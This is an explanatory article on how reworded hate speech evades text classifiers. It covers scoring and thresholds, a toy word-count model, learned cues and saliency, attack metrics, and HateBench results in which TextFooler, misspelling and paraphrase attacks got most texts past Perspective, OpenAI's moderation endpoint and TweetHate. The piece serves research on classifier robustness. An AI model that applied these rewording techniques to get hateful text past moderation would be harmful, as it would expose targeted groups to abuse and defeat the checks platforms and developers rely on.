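# How reworded hate speech gets classified as non-hate: decision-boundary evasion in text classifiers

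## What a hate speech classifier decides

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores a piece of text and compares the score with a cut-off to label the text hate or non-hate. Social networks and news sites run these programs on what their users post, and chatbot developers run them on what their models write. A site may block a post labelled hate, warn its author or send it to a human moderator. Anyone who wants to publish hateful text therefore has a reason to reword it until the label changes. A rewording counts as *evasion* if the classifier labelled the original hate but labels the new version non-hate, and people still read the new version as hateful.

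### Hate speech, toxicity and offence

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tests eight classifiers on text written by language models, adopts the United Nations' definition of hate speech. The definition covers communication in speech, writing or behaviour that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. The reason for the attack therefore matters more than how coarse the words are. For example, an INSULT aimed at a driver for jumping a queue is rude, but it becomes hate speech when aimed at members of GROUP for being GROUP.

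International law has no universal definition of hate speech, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, and the people who build classifiers write their own. Shen and colleagues kept only the eight classifiers whose definitions roughly matched the UN's, but even these definitions differ. TweetHate's covers discriminatory or pejorative speech towards individuals or groups, while BERT-HateXplain's requires hatred towards a targeted group or an intention to demean or insult its members.

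*Toxicity* is broader than hate speech. The term spread with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The comment doesn't have to target a group or an identity, and Perspective scores "identity attack" separately. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* also separates "Toxic" content from "Derogatory" comments, which target identity.

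A sentence can score high for toxicity without being hate speech. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) inserted a common English swear word into harmless sentences and sent both versions to Perspective. The toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 for "You are great" and from 0.02 to 0.68 for "Food is amazing", though neither sentence attacks anybody. The literature on evasion uses both toxicity and hate speech scores, but a fall in a toxicity score is weak evidence that a hate speech classifier would have changed its label.

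Language that is offensive but not hateful is a third category, and in practice the hardest to distinguish from hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, uses "offensive language" as an umbrella term that covers hate speech but also, for instance, personal attacks unrelated to the target's identity. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing at least one term from a hate speech word list. Three or more people sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. A majority of coders chose hate speech for only 5 percent of the tweets and offensive but not hateful for 76 percent.

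A classifier trained with only two labels has no separate label for the large middle group of tweets that are offensive but not hateful. When Gröndahl and colleagues ran five two-label models on these tweets, four labeled between 60 and 77 percent of them as hate. The fifth correctly labeled 89 percent as non-hate, but this was an artifact of its small vocabulary. It replaced over 40 percent of the words in an average sentence with the same "unknown word" symbol, which it had learned to associate with non-hate.

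### From text to score to label

A classifier given the post "GROUP are INSULT" first splits the text. A simple model cuts at the spaces and gets three words. BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, also cuts longer words into pieces. In an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), "scrolling" becomes "scroll" plus "ing". About 30,000 pieces are enough to spell out collections of text with millions of distinct words.

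Next the pieces become numbers. BERT turns each piece into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adjusts every list according to the pieces on both sides of it, so that the same word ends up with different numbers in different sentences. BERT also places a special marker at the start of each input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way of classifying from there: the marker's final list of numbers, $h(x)$, serves as a summary of the whole text $x$, and one last layer converts it into a probability for each label. With two labels that last step comes down to

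$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}, \qquad z(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b.$$

Training has fixed the list of weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The formula converts $z(x)$, which can be any number, into a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the weights so that the scores match, as closely as possible, the labels people gave to a large set of examples. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) explains that, for Perspective, annotators judged whether each text was toxic. Their oversights and disagreements also affect the score.

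Perspective's toxicity score represents how many people would perceive a comment as toxic, not how bad the comment is. According to its documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion thread, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious remark that half the readers miss.

The classifier compares the score with a *threshold* $\tau$, labeling the text hate if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and non-hate otherwise. The *decision boundary* is the set of texts whose score is exactly $\tau$, and a text's *margin* is the distance between its score and $\tau$. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. A text with $z(x) = 2$ has a score of 0.88, so it is labeled hate with a margin of 0.08. If rewording lowers $z$ to 1, the score falls to 0.73 and the label changes to non-hate, even though the text may be just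 as hateful.

Whoever runs the site chooses the threshold $\tau$. A plugin for Talk, the Coral Project's comment software, rejects comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.8 by default. A developer in the GitHub thread suggests starting at 0.7 and adds that the right value depends on which errors one can tolerate. A *false negative* is a hateful text labeled non-hate, and a *false positive* is a non-hateful text labeled hate. Lowering $\tau$ can reduce the number of false negatives but never increase it, and the reverse holds for false positives.

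Because hate speech is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than correct detections. Davidson and colleagues' classifier mislabelled about 5 percent of offensive but non-hateful tweets as hate. Their collection held roughly thirteen such tweets for every hateful one, so more than half of the tweets the classifier labelled hate were not hate speech by the coders' majority vote. Lowering the threshold to miss less hate speech would wrongly accuse more users, which is one reason operators keep thresholds high enough for some reworded hate speech to evade detection.

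### The main types of classifier

The oldest type of classifier still in the evasion literature counts words or characters. A word-count model multiplies the count of each word and short word sequence in the text by a weight, then adds up the results to get a $z(x)$ like the one above. The model of Davidson and colleagues works mostly in this way, with sequences of up to three words. It returns a probability for each of its three labels and chooses the most probable, so it needs no separate threshold. A character-count model does the same with runs of letters, such as GR, RO, OU and UP in GROUP. A misspelt GROUP therefore still shares some runs with the correct spelling, whereas in a word-count model a misspelling that never occurred in training shares nothing with the original word.

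The next type is the fine-tuned language model, such as BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. These models first learn from large amounts of ordinary text by filling in hidden words, then train further on texts with hate labels. Given a text, they return a probability for each label. All six openly available classifiers tested by Shen and colleagues are of this type. They take word order and context into account, which counting models mostly cannot, but the choice of design may matter less than this suggests. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained four kinds of model on the same Wikipedia comments, two that counted characters and two neural networks of the generation before BERT. All four had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.87, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect. Which texts people had labelled, and how they had labelled them, made far more difference than the choice of model.

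A hosted service runs the model on its owner's computers, and a website sends it texts over the internet. According to Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a request to Perspective contains the comment and the name of the attribute to score, such as toxicity, and the service returns a score out of 1.0. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that went into use for ten additional languages in December 2021. This model has no fixed vocabulary. It reads the text as raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, and learns during training how to group them.

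OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text and images but scores hate only in text. It returns an overall true-or-false flag, along with a true-or-false value and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. The "hate" category covers hostility based on a list of protected characteristics, such as race and caste, while hostility towards other groups, such as chess players, falls under "harassment". Reworded text could therefore lose the hate label and still be flagged overall, so a study's results depend on which output it counts. OpenAI also warns that anyone who relies on the scores may have to recalibrate because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. These upgrades move the decision boundary even when a customer keeps the same threshold.

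The newest type of classifier is a large language model that is given the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which take a written policy and the content to judge, and return a conclusion with their reasoning. A conventional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer the boundary from texts that people labelled under it. With the newer type, a moderator can change the rules by editing a document, without retraining the model. The model may not produce a numerical score, in which case the decision boundary is wherever the conclusion switches from one label to the other. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these models, which are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives.

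### Misses, evasions and rewordings that lose the hate

A non-hate label on something that began as hate speech can come about in three ways, and only one of them is evasion.

Classifiers often mislabel hate speech even when nobody is trying to fool them. Davidson and colleagues' model gave the hate label to 61 percent of the tweets that their coders had judged hateful. It labelled most of the rest "offensive", and the ones it labelled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or swear words. Newer classifiers do better, but on Shen and colleagues' machine-written texts, the eight classifiers still missed between 10 and 24 percent of the hateful ones before any attempt at evasion. Strictly speaking, these ordinary misses include hateful texts that were oblique from the outset, since there is no earlier version that the classifier caught.

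In a deliberate evasion, someone starts from a text $x$ that the classifier flags, with $s(x) \ge \tau$, and rewords it into $x'$ with $s(x') < \tau$, which readers still find hateful towards the same group. Studies of evasion usually select texts that the classifier already flags. For their attack experiments, Shen and colleagues chose 120 hateful texts that all three target classifiers had caught, so that ordinary misses would not be counted as evasions.

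Rewording can also remove the hatred. If "GROUP are INSULT" becomes "I disagree with GROUP about taxes", the score drops and the non-hate label is correct. The classifier's output cannot distinguish this case from an evasion, because in both the score falls from above the threshold to below it. Only human readers can tell the difference, and they do not always agree. In the data of Davidson and colleagues, 5 percent of the tweets were labelled hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3 percent by unanimous vote. One reader may therefore consider a slightly softened text an evasion while another considers it harmless.

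### What the person rewording a text can find out

The difficulty of evading a classifier depends partly on how much users can learn about its decisions. A user whose comment is rejected learns only the label. A user who can send texts directly to the scoring service also sees the score, and can tell when a rewording lowers it even if the label hasn't changed. This user still may not know the threshold, because the site sets it, not the service.

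Researchers mostly assume this limited, "black-box" access. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker can see labels and scores but not the model's design, weights or training data. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise assume the attacker controls the text but cannot inspect the weights, although one of their methods requires some knowledge of the training set.

Full or "white-box" access means having the model itself. The attacker can then calculate how each part of the input raises or lowers the score, which a black-box attacker has to find out by trial and error. Hosted services normally don't give white-box access, but attackers can train a surrogate, an imitation of the hidden classifier, and inspect that instead. Openly published models can be inspected directly. Anyone can download the six open classifiers that Shen and colleagues tested, or gpt-oss-safeguard, and try out rewordings in private,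 where no platform can notice the failed attempts.

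## How a rewording crosses the decision boundary

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, express evasion as three conditions, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Kurakin and colleagues. Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ the reworded one, $y$ the correct label for $x$, and $F$ the classifier, a function that returns a label for any text. Then

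$$F(x) = y, \qquad F(x') \neq y, \qquad x \sim x'.$$

For a hate speech classifier, $y$ is "hate". The condition $F(x) = y$ excludes hate speech that the classifier already missed before any rewording. The condition $x \sim x'$ means that people read the two texts as having the same meaning, and it is by far the hardest condition to define.

Chai and colleagues give the symbol $\sim$ two meanings. They first use it to mean "perceptually indistinguishable", a phrase from research on images. Later they require $x$ and $x'$ to belong to the same "identical meaning set", the collection of all texts that convey one meaning. They needed the change because misspelling INSULT in a post visibly alters the text but keeps its meaning.

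Identity of meaning is still an idealisation, because human judgements of meaning aren't transitive, as exact identity must be. Readers might judge that $x$ means the same as $x'$, and $x'$ the same as $x''$, but that $x$ and $x''$ differ. For example, they might accept each of ten slight softenings as faithful to the version before it, yet find the last version harmless when they compare it with the original. A test of evasion therefore has to compare the final wording with the first.

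Shen and colleagues used a looser test than identical meaning when they checked their reworded texts by hand. Annotators judged whether each text was still hateful and still targeted the same identity group. A rewording that replaces one accusation against GROUP with a different, equally hostile one passes this test, even though its meaning has changed. This test is closer to what a platform cares about, since a member of GROUP is no better off with the new accusation.

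### Why a limit on the size of the change suits images better than text

Shen and colleagues also give a formula, and it treats the problem quite differently:

$$x^* = x + \Delta x, \quad \|\Delta x\|_p < \varepsilon, \quad \underset{i}{\arg\max}\, P(y_i \mid x^*) \neq \underset{i}{\arg\max}\, P(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $x^*$ is the reworded text and $\Delta x$ is the change. The double bars denote a *norm*, a measure of the change's size, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit on that size, low enough that people should not notice the change. The last part requires the most probable label to differ between the two texts. The formula has no term for meaning because a small enough change is supposed to preserve it.

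For images, researchers consider the norm of a change a good proxy for what people notice, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023). A digital image is a grid of numbers, so one can add a little to each of them, and a common norm is the largest change to any single number. In a well-known example that Chai and colleagues retell, slight changes to the pixels of a panda photograph left it looking the same to people, but the classifier went from calling it a panda with 57.7 percent probability to calling it a gibbon with 99.3 percent.

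Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as an image can by making a pixel slightly brighter. Shen and colleagues define $x$ as a sequence of words from a dictionary, and adding 0.01 to a word doesn't produce another word. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is therefore unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot directly use gradients, which give the direction in which a tiny change to the input would alter the output fastest. An attacker can add small amounts to the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any real word.

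The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a rewording changes a text's meaning. Adding one word to "GROUP are INSULT" gives "GROUP are not INSULT", which denies the claim, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the hostility. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different texts can always be told apart, and propose judging a rewording by linguistic constraints instead. Depending on the situation, the new text may have to preserve meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or show no sign of tampering.

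The only essential constraint on rewording hate speech to evade a classifier is that the meaning must be preserved. Readers can correct for a misspelling, and a sympathetic audience may not mind that a post looks odd. Morris and colleagues make the same point about illegally shared PDFs: readers may know that someone altered the file but not care as long as the content is intact.

Much of the work on text has replaced the norm with a measure of similarity in meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a maximum norm for images and, for text, a minimum similarity between sentences, computed by a model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Measuring similarity is better than counting edits, but it is still a proxy for meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether reworded reviews kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree".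 The rewordings came from two programs that swap words for near-synonyms, using similarity measures to choose them. Both programs averaged below 4, with 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other.

The norm in Shen and colleagues' formula is therefore best read as notation carried over from image research. For their experiments, they report the share of words changed, similarity scores and the annotators' verdicts instead of the norm.

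### A toy classifier

A classifier with a handful of weights is enough to show how the label can change while the meaning stays put. Take a word-count model with a constant of −1.0, and write $\sigma(z)$ for the logistic function, the formula given earlier that converts $z$ into a score. GROUP has a weight of +0.8 and INSULT +2.2, while words such as "are" and "not" count for nothing. For "GROUP are INSULT",

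$$z = -1.0 + 0.8 + 2.2 = 2.0, \qquad \sigma(2.0) = 0.88.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to $z = 0$, the classifier labels the text as hate. Now suppose RARE is an uncommon synonym for INSULT with a weight of only +0.1, and FRIENDLY is a pleasant word with a weight of −1.2.

| Text | $z$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROUP are INSULT | 2.0 | 0.88 | hate |
| GROUP are RARE | −0.1 | 0.475 | non-hate |
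| GROUP are INSULT FRIENDLY FRIENDLY | −0.4 | 0.40 | non-hate |
| GROUP are not INSULT | 2.0 | 0.88 | hate |

Replacing INSULT with RARE removes evidence of hate, while adding FRIENDLY twice outweighs that evidence with evidence against hate. Spammers were already using the second method by 2004, padding their emails with innocuous words to get past filters that also added up weights. A reader who understands the words still finds an attack on GROUP in both rewordings. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which the classifier gives a denial of the insult the same score as the insult itself.

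Not every edit is enough. One FRIENDLY lowers $z$ only to 0.8, for a score of 0.69, and misspelling GROUP so that the classifier no longer recognises it lowers $z$ to 1.2, for a score of 0.77. The classifier still labels both versions hate. In general, a text crosses when the edit lowers $z$ by more than the gap between $z(x)$ and the value of $z$ at the threshold,

$$z_\tau = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

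At a threshold of 0.5, that gap is 2.0. At 0.8, $z_\tau$ is 1.39 and the gap shrinks to 0.61, so a single FRIENDLY would be enough. The same rewording can evade the classifier on one site but fail on another that runs the same model with a lower threshold.

Texts rarely land exactly on the boundary, because word counts are whole numbers. "GROUP are RARE RARE" does, with a $z$ of exactly 0 and a score of exactly 0.5, so the classifier labels it hate, but it labels the version with one RARE non-hate.

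A neural classifier has no fixed weight for each word, but its last layer works like the toy. Because $z(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the model's summary of the text, a rewording changes $z$ by

$$z(x') - z(x) = w \cdot \bigl(h(x') - h(x)\bigr).$$

Only the part of the change in $h(x)$ that lies along $w$ affects the label. A thorough rewrite can leave the score unchanged if it moves $h(x)$ only in other directions, while a small edit can lower the score sharply if it moves $h(x)$ opposite to $w$. The person making the edit can't predict its effect by adding up the effects of individual words, and usually has to test it.

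### Learned cues instead of meaning

Training produces these weights by bringing the model's scores closer to the labels. If most training texts that contain INSULT are labeled "hate", INSULT gets a large weight. Pleasant words occur mostly in harmless texts, so they get negative weights. An equivalent of INSULT that hardly appears in the training data gets almost no weight, however offensive people find it. Training does not require the model to represent why the annotators found a text hateful.

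A pattern can correlate with the toxic label in training data without a model relying on it, so Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested for reliance by editing texts. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. They used one language model to propose surface patterns and kept those that statistical tests linked to the toxic label. They then used a second language model to rewrite comments without a given pattern while keeping the meaning, and a further model to check the rewrites. Removing derogatory terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points for BERT and 66 for RoBERTa. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered it by 52 and 51 points, and removing frequent use of "you" lowered it by about 40 points for each model.

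These figures exaggerate the effect of each cue alone. When cues occurred together, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them in the same edit, and they describe the falls as upper bounds. A comment may also be less toxic without its derogatory words, in which case part of the fall is correct. Editing alone does not explain the falls, though. When the researchers applied the same procedure to film reviews and removed words typical of positive or negative opinions, BERT's probabilities moved by less than one point on average.

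Large language models used as classifiers depend less on such cues, though some still do. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences built from templates with a slot for the name of a group. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of at least 0.953. But changing only the group's name reversed the verdict on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for the most sensitive model and 0.9 percent for the least sensitive. These reversals show that a group's name alone can change a decision, though they are not evasions, because the new sentence attacks a different group.

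If cues drive the score, harmless texts that contain them should score too high. *DART* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to answer questions about differences between groups, reports such a case. After the training, the model's hate scores rose sharply, even on test items that only mentioned a group or argued against hate speech, while its toxicity scores fell. The paper attributes the rise to detectors that react to words, since an answer often has to repeat a hostile claim to refute it. The method's developers have an interest in this explanation, because the alternative is that their training made the model worse, but they tested it by having another model reword the answers whose hate scores had risen most. The share that the detector flagged fell from 68 to 46 percent, so wording explains part of the rise but perhaps not all of it.

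Some of the cues a classifier learns are legitimate evidence. The name of a group is one, because hate speech by definition refers to an identity. Ravuru and Srivastava found signs of a trade-off when they used one correction method to weaken the link between identity terms and toxicity. For all eight identity groups in the data, the resulting model was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than a model corrected in the same way for insulting words alone. A model that ignores group names is less likely to flag comments that merely mention a group, but it loses a cue that helped it detect attacks.

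### Which words carry the weight

Changing one word at a time and recording the score can show which words matter most, even in a hosted classifier. Shen and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and the open model TweetHate this way, using 1,000 machine-written texts from their collection. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and measured how much the score changed. They then rescaled these changes within each text and multiplied each by the largest change that any candidate replacement for the word could produce. The resulting *saliency* score estimates how much the classifier's decision depends on the word.

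The fifteen most influential words for each classifier were mostly identity terms and derogatory words. The same word for a sexual orientation came first on all three lists, and "weak", "lack" and "confused" appeared on all three. The lists overlapped in this way although three different organisations built the classifiers, which is consistent with the idea that classifiers learn similar cues from similar labels. Perspective's list also included "sure", which has no obvious connection with hate.

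Shen and colleagues' method affected which words could appear on the lists. They asked language models to write about 34 identity groups, so identity terms were bound to be common, and they dropped every word that occurred fewer than 20 times. A rare slur could therefore be missing from the lists even if it had a very large effect.

Changing one word at a time can also make an important word look unimportant when the text contains other evidence of hate. In the toy classifier, replacing INSULT with an unknown word in "GROUP are INSULT" lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.45. If the text contains INSULT twice, its score is 0.985, and replacing one INSULT lowers it only to 0.88. The word's weight is 2.2 in both cases, but its apparent importance falls from 0.43 to 0.10 because the remaining INSULT keeps the score high, and the same weight changes the score less near 1.

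Shen and colleagues also computed saliency before and after rewording with TextFooler, which got about 97 percent of the test texts past each of the three classifiers. TextFooler tended to replace identity terms and negative words with words of similar meaning, and the replacements influenced the score less than the originals did. TextFooler would be expected to change influential words, because it chooses its targets by removing words and measuring how the score changes, which is almost the same test as the saliency analysis. The drop in influence is more informative, because it shows that the replacements had less weight than the original words despite their similar meaning, as with RARE and INSULT in the toy example.

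According to Shen and colleagues, some of the reworded texts were no longer hateful mainly because the programs had changed too many identity terms, the words referring to the group. The words that most influence the classifier can also be the ones that identify whom the text attacks. When the researchers barred TextFooler from changing identity terms, it still succeeded against all three classifiers most of the time, and more of its rewordings stayed hateful. Some of the classifiers' weakness may lie in small parts of a network. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) traces it to individual attention heads, the components that relate words to one another.

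### What the usual illustrations can show

The most common illustration of evasion is a pair of sentences that mean the same thing but get different labels. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in a dismissive review changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Any reader can confirm that the review's opinion stayed the same, so the pair proves that such a failure exists. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because an author can search through thousands of attempts and print one.

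With hate speech, readers also have to check that the original was hateful and that the new version still is. Chai and colleagues print three pairs from earlier studies, and two are doubtful. In one, a mild insult that could apply to anybody replaces a sexist one, which arguably removes what made the sentence hateful. In the other, a death threat against "you" becomes a euphemism. The new version is still a threat, but neither version mentions a group or an identity, so neither is hate speech under the United Nations' definition.

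A table of scores also shows how far each text fell below the threshold. In the toy example, lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch "GROUP are RARE" at 0.475 but not the padded version at 0.40. Differences between scores are harder to interpret, because the logistic function compresses both ends of the scale. A fall from 0.99 to 0.88 looks small and doesn't change the label, but it takes a drop of 2.6 in $z$, more than the 2.1 needed to fall from 0.88 to 0.475.

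Drawings of the boundary itself are the most misleading. A typical diagram shows a line between hateful and harmless texts, with an arrow carrying one text across. This illustrates the definition well, but the distances are invented. A flat drawing can be accurate only when two quantities determine the score. For toy texts that contain GROUP once, one could plot the number of INSULTs, $i$, against the number of FRIENDLYs, $f$. The boundary is then the straight line $2.2i - 1.2f = 0.2$, and the possible texts are the grid points around it. In the base version of BERT, however, $h(x)$ contains 768 numbers. *DeepView* (2019), which proposes a method for drawing classifiers, explains that reducing a full high-dimensional classifier to two dimensions without guidance would lose a drastic amount of information.

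Researchers often use t-SNE to reduce each text's list of numbers to a point on a flat page. It converts the distances between the lists into probabilities that one text is a neighbour of another, then arranges the points so that their neighbour probabilities match these as closely as possible. Shen and colleagues used t-SNE to compare human-written texts with the output of six language models. GPT-4's texts lay farthest from the human ones. Shen and colleagues suggest this could explain why classifiers did worse on them. Their plot compares sources of text rather than hate with non-hate, so it cannot show how close any text is to the boundary.

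Even as a map of texts, a t-SNE plot can mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that strongly separated and barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plot. The reason lies in the formula for the probability that text $j$ is a neighbour of text $i$,

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

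where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two texts and $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of $i$ extends. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. Suppose one neighbour is at distance 1 and another at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances puts them at about 10.05 and 10.20, almost equally far away, and the plot doesn't change.

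Bergam and colleagues show that tiny changes to the distances between data points can produce completely different t-SNE plots, and that one badly placed point can destroy a clear pattern of clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes a case where the best solution puts essentially all the points in the same place. Earlier proofs guarantee that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain well-separated ones, so the plots are useful for exploring data, but a plot that shows separate clusters is not reliable evidence that the data contain them.

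Even if t-SNE preserved every distance between texts, it would not take the decision boundary into account, because it never uses the weights $w$, the constant $b$ or the threshold $\tau$. For example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the boundary but leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. *DeepVisualInsight* (2022) therefore treats nearness to the boundary as a separate property that a projection must be designed to preserve.

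A plot can show the distance correctly if its horizontal axis is built for that purpose. *Meta Dropout* (2019) places each point horizontally according to its position along $w$, the direction at right angles to the boundary, and uses t-SNE only for the vertical axis. The boundary then becomes a vertical line, and the horizontal gap between a text and that line is the true distance in the last layer's space,

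$$d(x) = \frac{z(x) - z_\tau}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

This is the distance from a summary of the text to the boundary, not the amount of rewording needed to cross it. In the toy classifier, replacing INSULT with one RARE covers the same distance as adding two FRIENDLYs.

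## How evasion is measured

Experiments on evasion mostly count how many texts cross the decision boundary, not how far they move. The standard count is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempted rewordings that the classifier labels non-hate. Researchers usually attempt only texts that the classifier caught in their original wording, so

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{caught texts whose rewording gets the label non-hate}}{\text{caught texts that the attacker tried to reword}}.$$

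Suppose a test set contains 1,000 hateful texts and the classifier catches 900. Its *recall*, the share of hateful texts that it labels hate, is 90 percent. A method with a success rate of 80 percent turns 720 of the 900 into misses and leaves 180 caught. The classifier still misses the 100 texts that it missed from the start, so its *after-attack recall* is 180 out of 1,000, or 18 percent. In general,

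$$\text{recall}_{\text{after}} = \text{recall}_{\text{before}} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

Chai and colleagues describe the test set used to calculate after-attack figures as a combination of reworded versions of the texts the classifier had classified correctly and unchanged copies of the texts it had misclassified.

The measured success rate depends on the denominator. A researcher who reworded all 1,000 texts and counted every non-hate label would report a success rate of at least 82 percent, because the 100 original misses would count as successes. If the classifier had originally caught only 500 of the texts, the same rewording method would appear to succeed 90 percent of the time.

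*After-attack accuracy* is the share of all texts, hateful and harmless, that the classifier still labels correctly. It depends heavily on how many harmless texts the test set contains. If the example also includes 9,000 harmless texts and the classifier labels 95 percent of them correctly, the attack lowers accuracy only from 94.5 to 87.3 percent, although the classifier now misses 82 percent of the hate speech. With 1,000 harmless texts instead, the same attack lowers accuracy from 92.5 to 56.5 percent.

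Published results are hard to compare because researchers report different metrics. Among the recent experiments that Chai and colleagues list, some report accuracy, some F1 and some the attack success rate. Some falls in accuracy can be converted to success rates, assuming that the researchers attacked every text the classifier had labelled correctly. On that assumption, Aggarwal and Vishwakarma's character-level attack, which cut a hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8 to 13.1 percent, had a success rate of about 86 percent. Kumbam and colleagues' attack, which left another classifier with 70 percent of its original accuracy, had a success rate of 30 percent. Converting a fall in F1 requires knowing how many false positives the classifier made.

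An attack can have a high success rate even if most rewordings fail, because attack programs try many versions of each text and only one has to work. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the classifier, 100 tries would succeed for 99.4 percent of texts. Many programs also stop as soon as the label changes, so their final versions may score just below the threshold. A site with a slightly lower threshold could catch some of them.

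### Similarity, words changed, fluency and queries

The success rate doesn't measure how the rewording changed the text, so researchers report other metrics alongside it. The simplest is the *share of words changed*, in which a one-letter misspelling counts the same as a completely different word.

*Semantic similarity* is the proxy for meaning introduced earlier. Shen and colleagues computed it with a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Researchers usually compare the lists of numbers that such a model gives for two texts, $u$ and $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them,

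$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Shen and colleagues also report METEOR, a score based on matching the individual words of the two texts.

*Fluency* is a measure of how natural the new text looks. Shen and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, an older language model that assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. For a text of $n$ words, the *perplexity* is

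$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

If GPT-2 gave every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Misspellings raise perplexity sharply, even when readers hardly notice them.

The *number of queries* is how many times the attack program sends a version of the text to the classifier. It matters because platforms can limit requests or notice hundreds of nearly identical ones.

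The share of words changed, fluency and similarity scores don't measure whether a reworded text is still hateful. If an attacker replaces GROUP with "people" in a long post, the post no longer attacks GROUP, but only a tiny share of its words has changed, it remains fluent and its similarity score probably stays high. Of the metrics described here, only the *still-hateful rate*, the share of reworded texts that human judges still find hateful towards the same group, would reflect this change in meaning.

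### The HateBench experiment

Shen and colleagues presented HateBench at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Its main rewording test used 120 machine-written hateful texts, chosen at random from those that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate had all caught. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score instead of the broader toxicity score, so the test concerns something close to hate speech.

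Five automated methods reworded the texts. Four of them find the parts of a text that most influence the classifier's prediction and edit those first. DeepWordBug misspells words, TextBugger mixes misspellings with synonyms, and PWWS and TextFooler substitute words of similar meaning. The fifth uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text.

| Method | Kind of edit | ASR, Perspective | ASR, OpenAI | ASR, TweetHate | Average queries per text |
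|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.758 | 82–126 |
| TextBugger | misspellings and synonyms | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 131–194 |
| PWWS | synonyms | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 456–504 |
| TextFooler | similar words | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 207–329 |
| Paraphrase | whole text | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.833 | 11–19 |

TextFooler was the most successful attack against all three classifiers. The gap between 0.966 and 0.975 amounts to about one text, so these results don't show that any classifier resists it better than the others. Misspellings were the least successful kind of edit, but they still got about three quarters of the texts past the classifiers.

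If TextFooler succeeded as often on all the hateful texts that Perspective catches as it did on the 120 texts, Perspective's recall on Shen and colleagues' full collection would fall from 0.867 to about 0.03. This estimate is rough because the 120 texts are not a random sample of what Perspective catches. The other two classifiers had to catch them too, so the texts may be unusually blatant.

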